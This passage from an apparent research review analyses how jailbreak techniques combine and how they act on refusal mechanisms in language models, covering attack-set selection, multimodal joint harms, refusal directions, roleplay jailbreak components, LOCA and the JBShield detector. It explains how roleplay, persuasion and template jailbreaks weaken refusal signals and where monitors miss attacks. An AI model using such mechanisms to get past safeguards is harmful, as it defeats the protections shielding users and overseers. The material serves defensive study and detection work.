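For a defender, a more useful v(S) is how safe a model becomes after the attacks in a set S are used to improve it. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) built A-MESS on this idea in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*. Defenders can train the model on the attacks or put examples based on them in its prompt. Either way, v(S) is how well the defended model performs on held-out attacks, sometimes with a penalty for refusing harmless requests.

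An attack that often succeeds isn't necessarily useful for defence. Zhou and colleagues ranked ten types of attack by their success rate against an undefended Llama-3-8B, and by how much each improved the model's safety when used for examples in the prompt. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.215. The type with the highest success rate, 62%, ranked seventh in usefulness, while a type that never succeeded ranked second.

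This is a useful warning, but with only ten attack types, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The usefulness scores were also close together, at 0.904 for first place and 0.846 for seventh, so a little noise could change the order.

The value of an attack also depends on which others the defender uses. Zhou and colleagues point out that two attacks may be redundant if they expose the same weakness, and complementary if they expose different ones. In the terms used for ablation, redundant attacks have a negative interaction and complementary attacks can have a positive one. The next table shows how sets of attacks chosen in different ways performed on another model, Ministral-3-8B. The score is weighted 80% on resisting attacks and 20% on answering harmless requests. The undefended model scored 0.196.

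| How the attack types were chosen | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|
| At random, average of five sets | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest success rates | 0.572 | 0.861 |
| Most useful individually | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| A-MESS | 0.854 | 0.940 |

Choosing the individually most useful attacks worked badly. Adding the third and fourth most useful types to the first two raised the score by only 0.007, which would be expected if the types were largely redundant. The best pair A-MESS found included a type outside the individual top two, which suggests that it complemented its partner. Confirming that the types were redundant or complementary would also require the score of each type alone.

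Choosing attack types by success rate seems to work better here than the low correlation suggests. The two most successful types did worse than random pairs, but the four most successful scored 0.861, probably because they included both members of the best pair. Random sets of four scored lower than random sets of two, so either an average of five sets is noisy or some attacks make the defence worse when combined with others.

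Zhou and colleagues also compared selection methods on 90 artificial functions of 20 attacks, whose values they could calculate for every subset. For sets of three to nine attacks, ranking by exact Shapley values achieved 61% to 69% of the possible improvement over random choice, while adding whichever attack helped most at each step achieved 83% to 85%. This illustrates why giving each attack a single score is a poor way to choose a set. But they built redundancy and complementarity into the functions, so the results can't show how common either is among real attacks.

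Measuring every subset of ten attack types would require 1,024 defended models. In a third experiment, which used the attacks to train Qwen2.5-7B, a surrogate fitted to 200 subsets predicted the values of unseen subsets with an R² of about 0.83. A defender could use the surrogate to shortlist subsets and then measure the best few directly. The results apply only to the model and defence tested, so a developer would need to repeat the measurements after a major change to either.

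### Recognising several techniques in one conversation

Real attacks don't come with their techniques labelled, so researchers must add labels to study combinations outside an experiment. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) asked 48 participants from a university course to attack a small Italian language model, then labelled the techniques in the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand. Most conversations had more than one label.

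The researchers used 91 of the successful attacks to test whether GPT-5, a 2025 model, could detect jailbreak attempts. It recognised 65.9% of them without help and 78.0% when its prompt included their classification of techniques. The classification helped in 13 cases and hurt in two, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But all 91 conversations were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test would need to include harmless conversations to measure how many false alarms the classification causes.

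Identifying the techniques was much harder. On average, GPT-5 found only 22% of the labelled technique families in a conversation without the classification and 26% with it. At the higher rate, if the model missed each family independently, it would recognise both members of a pair only about 7% of the time. Labels this incomplete are inadequate for measuring how techniques interact, although a defender can block an attack without naming its techniques. Newer models may do better.

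Even perfect labels wouldn't be enough to estimate an interaction from these conversations, because the attackers chose their own combinations. Someone who adds a second technique after the first has failed is probably dealing with a harder request, which would make the combination look weaker than it is. A more skilled attacker may combine more techniques, which would make combinations look stronger. The factorial test avoids both problems by applying every condition to the same requests.

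### Harmless images and text that are harmful together

Some combinations are harmful even though each part looks harmless. *COMIC* (2026) notes that harm in memes often comes from the interaction of text, layout and context, and cites Hateful Memes, a benchmark that Facebook researchers released in 2020. The benchmark pairs some hateful memes with near-copies made harmless by a different picture or caption. A classifier given only the picture or only the caption can't tell such memes apart.

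Newer tests apply the same idea to models that answer questions about images. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, give an example about food:

| Request | Photo of fresh food | Photo of spoiled food |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the dish | Harmless | Harmless |
| Explain how to serve the dish | Harmless | Harmful |

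If harm counts as 1, this is the AND rule, with an interaction of +1. A filter that checks only the request can't block the harmful case without also blocking the same question about fresh food, and one that checks only the photo can't block it without also blocking a harmless description. Blocking whatever either filter flags causes more false alarms, because it stops two of the three harmless cases.

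*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle such cases. For each of 8,187 image-text pairs, people graded the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Models classified about 90% of combinations correctly when all three were unsafe, but between 20% and 55% when the image and text were each safe and the combination was unsafe. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had graded both the image and the text correctly.

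The models also made the opposite mistake, often rating a safe or borderline combination as unsafe because one part looked unsafe. Changing the instructions mainly reduced one error while increasing the other. When Palaskar and colleagues told Gemini 1.5, a model from 2024, to be helpful instead of harmless, its refusal rate fell from 62.4% to 10.4% on borderline requests, but also from 90.8% to 53.9% on unsafe ones.

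Part of the difficulty may be in understanding the image. *MSTS* (2025) contains 400 unsafe prompts that combine images and text. Two models gave unsafe answers more often to these prompts than to text-only versions with the same meaning, so the difference must come from how the models process images.

### Tests that models can pass by looking at one part

A high score on one of these tests doesn't prove that a model combined the image and the text. Zhang and colleagues found that in each of five public benchmarks, the image alone revealed much of the answer.

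Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found that image size alone could predict most of the safety labels in the chat part of MSSBench, a benchmark introduced by *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024). The safe and unsafe photographs came from different sources, and the unsafe ones tended to be larger. A rule that labeled an image unsafe if its longest side exceeded 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time. Of the seven commercial models tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.2%.

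Barrios and Barrios then selected 88 pairs of images matched for size. The rule's score fell to 50%, which is chance, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 71.0%. The best current models can therefore judge many such situations without this shortcut, though the images in this smaller set may still differ in photographic style.

Zhang and colleagues removed the single-part shortcuts by building 600 groups like the food example, each with two scenes and two requests. Exactly one of the four combinations in each group is unsafe, and a rule that uses only the image or only the request can't rank it first in more than half of the groups. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to identify the unsafe combination. The probe ranked it first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for the smaller SmolVLM2-2.2B.

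A probe that received separate encodings of the image and the request did almost as well, with 93.0% and 85.9%. A linear probe on separate encodings can only add a score for the image to a score for the request, but addition is enough to rank an AND correctly. If spoiled food adds 1 and a request to serve it adds 1, the harmful combination scores 2 and the others score 0 or 1. The test therefore shows that the probe uses both parts, but not that the model represents their interaction.

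The probe could also be adding two shortcuts. The photographs came from MSSBench, and some may be recognizable as such. The harmless requests for a description came from a list of only eight.

### What separate filters can and can't do

A system that checks images and text separately can still catch some joint harms if it passes on graded scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. The image score has to measure how hazardous the scene is, and the text score has to measure how much the request involves acting on it. In the food example, checking whether each part is harmful alone would give "no" both times.

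Adding separate scores for each part of a prompt fails when the same part raises the risk in one combination and lowers it in another. For example, a user might send a photo of peanuts or cheese and ask how to serve it to a guest with either a nut allergy or a milk allergy. Peanuts are dangerous for the first guest and cheese for the second, but the other two combinations are harmless. Each photo and each request appears once in the harmful pair of combinations and once in the harmless pair, so the two pairs have the same total score. No choice of scores can therefore put both harmful combinations above both harmless ones. A filter needs to examine the photo and the request together to classify all four correctly.

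An image can also make alarming text harmless. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) gives the example of "shoot!!" with a picture of people playing basketball, and finds that models often judge safety from only part of the information. A filter that blocks the text before processing the picture can't correct the error later.

A useful test for a filter would therefore include all four combinations of two images and two requests. Some of these groups of four would follow the AND rule, and others would reverse as in the allergy example. The test should also use new images and sources. When Zhang and colleagues trained probes on one public benchmark and applied them to another, the probes' ranking scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

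A model may detect a danger but not mention it in its answer. Barrios and Barrios asked Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, to rate the risk in 150 pairs of safe and unsafe scenes, and it rated the unsafe scene higher in 92% of them. When they asked the users' questions without a safety instruction, its answers mentioned a risk for 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones.

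## Combinations of internal concepts behind refusal

A model can detect a danger and still answer as if it had not. A jailbreak might succeed by keeping the model from detecting the harm, by weakening the link between detecting harm and refusing, or by several such changes at once. The effects of combined changes may add up, or the changes may interact.

The best-known early account of refusal, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), found one direction in each chat model's activations that was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions.

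Later work has complicated this account without overturning it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime or to answer an incomplete question. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet steering along any of them made models refuse more requests of every kind, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. The different kinds of refusal share a core of SAE features and add a few of their own, which may explain why steering along different directions had such similar effects.

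The strong steering may make the directions look more alike than they are. In the main results, Gemma refused over 90% of both harmful and harmless requests whichever direction the researchers used, so differences between the directions could hardly show. But *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found a dominant direction shared by refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge.

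Even if all refusals pass through one direction, a jailbreak may involve several concepts. One direction can combine evidence from many earlier features, just as one log-odds score can.

### Recognising harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations at two token positions in three open models. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. At the last token before the answer, they grouped mainly by whether the model then refused.

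The researchers then asked a model whether various requests could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. On harmless requests, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not, because that direction may make words like "No" more likely whatever the question, which would hide any rise in perceived harm.

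Jailbreaks that added optimised text or placed the request in a template generally weakened the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the request register as harmless.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found a similar split. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and scored how much of the usual difference between their activations remained under roleplay, with 1 meaning all of it. In the later layers of three models, when roleplay overcame a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer begins. When the model still refused, the score where the answer begins was 0.26 to 0.30. The signal weakened in both cases, but more when the model complied.

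### Features specific to one kind of jailbreak

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether jailbreaks share a common mechanism. They applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five open models. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 methods and 300 requests would give 10,500. Probes trained on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted which attempts would succeed with above 80% accuracy for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

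The probes did much worse on unfamiliar methods. Kirch and colleagues left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than chance. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety training. They conclude that different methods exploit different features.

This is plausible, but part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Success rates varied greatly between methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. A probe could therefore do fairly well by recognising the method rather than anything that causes success, and it would then fail on a new method. Testing probes on successes and failures within a single method would separate the two explanations. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that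 there may be universal features their probes can't detect.

The study also offers some indirect evidence about interactions. A linear probe can only add up evidence from the activations, while a nonlinear one can represent interactions. The two differed only modestly in accuracy. Using the nonlinear probes to guide changes to the activations had larger effects than using the linear ones, including making models more likely to refuse. But the linear method added one fixed direction everywhere, while the nonlinear method adjusted each activation in repeated steps, so the advantage may not come from interactions.

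### LOCA: restoring refusal with few changes

If jailbreaks work in different ways, each one may need its own explanation. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduces LOCA, a method for finding such explanations. Given a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers, LOCA searches for a small set of changes to the model's activations on the jailbreak version that restores the refusal.

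Each change takes one SAE feature direction at one token and replaces the jailbreak's value along it with the value from the refused request. The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the original request until each token of the jailbreak request has a counterpart. The search has four steps:

1. Compare the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer under the two prompts, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical.
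2. For every token and feature, estimate how much the change would reduce the divergence. The estimate is the derivative of the divergence along the feature's direction, multiplied by the gap between the two prompts' values.
3. Make the change with the largest predicted reduction.
4. Recalculate all the estimates with that change in place, and repeat for up to 20 changes.

The fourth step matters because the effect of one change can depend on earlier changes. Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on successful jailbreaks from the dataset that Kirch and colleagues built.

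| Model | Pairs of prompts | Average number of changes | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 225 | 6–8 | Early layers |
| Gemma-3-27B | 140 | 9 | Layer 36 onwards |
| Qwen-3-8B | 222 | 10 | Layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 334 | 12 | Around layer 10 |

One figure caption gives 50 requests for Llama and Gemma-3, which differs from the numbers in the text. The often-quoted average of six applies only to Llama. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted to this task generally failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes.

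The researchers used four measures. The first two were the distance, in KL divergence and in logits, between the first-token prediction and the original one as changes accumulated. The third was the number of changes needed before the most likely first token matched that of the original refusal. The fourth was the share of prompts for which it matched after all 20 changes, which reached 100% at layer 7 in Llama.

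An ablation study on Gemma-2 tested why LOCA worked better. It compared the full method with two variants that ranked the candidates only once. One averaged the derivatives over all tokens, and the other used separate derivatives for each token. The full method beat both on every measure, so re-ranking helped beyond the benefit of treating tokens separately. LOCA took about 7 seconds per prompt, compared with 2 for the earlier methods.

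The number of changes is a rough measure of how much a jailbreak altered, because LOCA chooses one change at a time and may miss a smaller set. Prompts on which it fails are counted as 20 changes, so the reported average is too low. Matching the first token doesn't guarantee a refusal, since some jailbroken answers start like a refusal and then comply. Kumar and Ahuja also checked full answers for 50 Llama prompts. LOCA again did best, but only after all 20 changes, so the check doesn't establish that six are enough to prevent a harmful answer.

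The explanations are also harder to interpret because matching the tokens of the two requests at random worked about as well as matching them in order. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens of the original request carry similar safety information. If so, some changes may restore refusal by adding a general signal of harm, without reversing what the jailbreak did.

### Needed together, but not necessarily synergistic

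A model may refuse only after several concepts change even if the effects of those changes simply add in log-odds, because only the full set may cross the threshold for refusal, as in the earlier examples of additive evidence. This pattern alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the concepts are synergistic.

One of Kumar and Ahuja's examples resembles this. LOCA made five changes to a jailbreak at an early layer of Llama, and the KL divergence after each was 4.03, 2.71, 0.99, 0.77 and 0.40. If the first token of the original refusal was almost certain, its probability after each change was about 2%, 7%, 37%, 46% and 67%. The model switched to refusal at the fifth change, but the probability had already been rising, and the fifth change raised the token's log-odds less than the second or the third did.

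At a middle layer, two changes were enough for the same prompt. The first strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, leaving a divergence of 0.77. The second weakened a feature associated with writing code, and with both changes the divergence was 0.04. This suggests that the jailbreak worked partly by making the request resemble a harmless programming task. But the interaction between the two changes depends on four outputs, and the paper doesn't report the divergence before any change or after the second change alone.

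Telling synergy apart from a threshold requires measuring the log-odds of refusal with different subsets of the changes applied. For six changes, a quick test needs 14 measurements: with no changes, with all six, with each one alone, and with each one left out. If the effects add, each change has the same effect alone as it does when the other five are in place. Measuring all 64 subsets would also show which groups interact. LOCA reports only the results of adding changes in the order it selected them, so it doesn't measure synergy.

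Re-ranking helps, which is some evidence that the changes interact. If every change only added to one refusal score, making one change would rescale the estimates for the others by the same factor, and their ranking would stay the same. But the interactions could easily be redundancies. SAE directions can overlap, so correcting one feature may partly correct another, and a method that ranks only once could waste changes on near-duplicates. LOCA is also poorly suited to finding pure synergy. It picks each change for its predicted effect at that moment, so it could miss a pair in which neither change does anything alone.

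### Roleplay prompts, component by component

Chowdhury and colleagues tested combinations more directly. They divided roleplay prompts into three parts (a persona, a scenario, and a set of task and output instructions), then tested all eight combinations of these parts on four open models, using 457 harmful requests from two benchmarks. They measured harmful compliance, the share of answers that gave concrete help towards a harmful goal.

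With no persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by an average of 38.4 percentage points. Adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Each had a smaller effect without the other, so their interaction, measured in percentage points, was positive. Adding the persona to both raised compliance by a further 12.4 points. As with LOCA, a threshold applied to additive evidence could produce this pattern.

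The researchers then edited the activations just before the answer to undo the average effect of adding one component. In Llama-3.1-8B, undoing the scenario's effect cut harmful compliance by 54.5 points without the persona but by only 14.1 points with it. So a component's internal effect also depends on which other components are present.

For the instructions, they located two influential parts of Llama, a group of attention heads and an MLP, a block that processes each token separately. They replaced the outputs of these parts with outputs from a run without the instructions:

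| Parts replaced | Fall in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Attention heads | 34.4 points |
| MLP | 40.6 points |
| Both | 53.1 points |

The joint fall is 21.9 points smaller than the sum of the separate falls. Because these figures describe removals, the sign reverses, as it did for the French features, so the interaction is +21.9 points. A positive interaction is expected if the jailbreak relies partly on both together, not if they are redundant.

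This is only weak evidence of a joint mechanism, because the test used 32 requests and compliance can't fall below zero. If compliance started at about 60%, for example, two replacements that blocked attacks independently of each other would cut it by about 52 percentage points, close to the observed 53.1.

### Detecting two concepts together

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) defends against jailbreaks by detecting two concepts together: a toxic concept, which distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a jailbreak concept, which distinguishes jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. The detector flags a prompt only when both exceed their thresholds. Across five open models and nine kinds of attack, its average accuracy was 0.95 and its average F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was 0.94. Calibrating it for each attack required only 90 example prompts.

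When JBShield flags a prompt, it strengthens the toxic concept and weakens the jailbreak concept in the model's activations. This reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The researchers also tested each edit alone, which gives all four outputs needed to measure the interaction.

| Edit to the activations | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Strengthen the toxic concept | 13% |
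| Weaken the jailbreak concept | 12% |
| Both | 2% |

Each edit alone stops about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. With both edits, 2.6% of attacks would still succeed if the edits worked independently, and 1.3% would if their effects added in log-odds. The observed rate of 2% lies between these predictions, so the averages show no clear synergy.

But averages can hide interactions. One attack, in which the harmful request is only implied, always succeeded against an undefended Mistral-7B and against the model with either edit alone, but never with both edits. Blocking this attack followed the AND rule, though again a threshold could explain this result.

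The detector flags a prompt only when it finds both concepts, but this rule doesn't show that the model itself combines them the same way. The rule should at least prevent false alarms on prompts that contain only one concept. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the harmful requests in 850 jailbreak prompts with harmless ones. On three models, the detector correctly passed 91% to 97% of the altered prompts. On Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, it passed only 19%, because it also found the toxic concept in most of the harmless versions. The detector's high average accuracy comes from an easier comparison between jailbreaks and ordinary instructions.

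### Monitors for defenders

A useful monitor would use the two signals that Zhao and colleagues separated to flag requests that the model represents as harmful but is not about to refuse. Their detector, Latent Guard, uses only the harmfulness signal. On Qwen2-7B, it caught 75% of successful persuasion jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe prompts. On template jailbreaks, Latent Guard caught 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%. Since the two detectors miss different attacks, using both may work better than using either alone.

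A monitor for conjunctions needs testing on harmless prompts that contain only one of the parts, such as ordinary roleplay or factual questions about dangerous subjects. It also needs testing on attack methods that were not used to calibrate it. JBShield usually transferred well to new attacks, but its F1 score fell below 0.2 on one of them.

Safeguards that rely on a single direction need more caution, because strengthening refusal can make a model less useful without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When Chowdhury and colleagues reversed the scenario's internal effect, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. An audit based on a single direction is also incomplete. In *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) used a factorization machine, a model that can represent interactions between features,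 and found evidence of redundancy among the features behind refusal. As with self-repair, testing those features one at a time could make important ones look irrelevant, so an audit should also measure them in groups.
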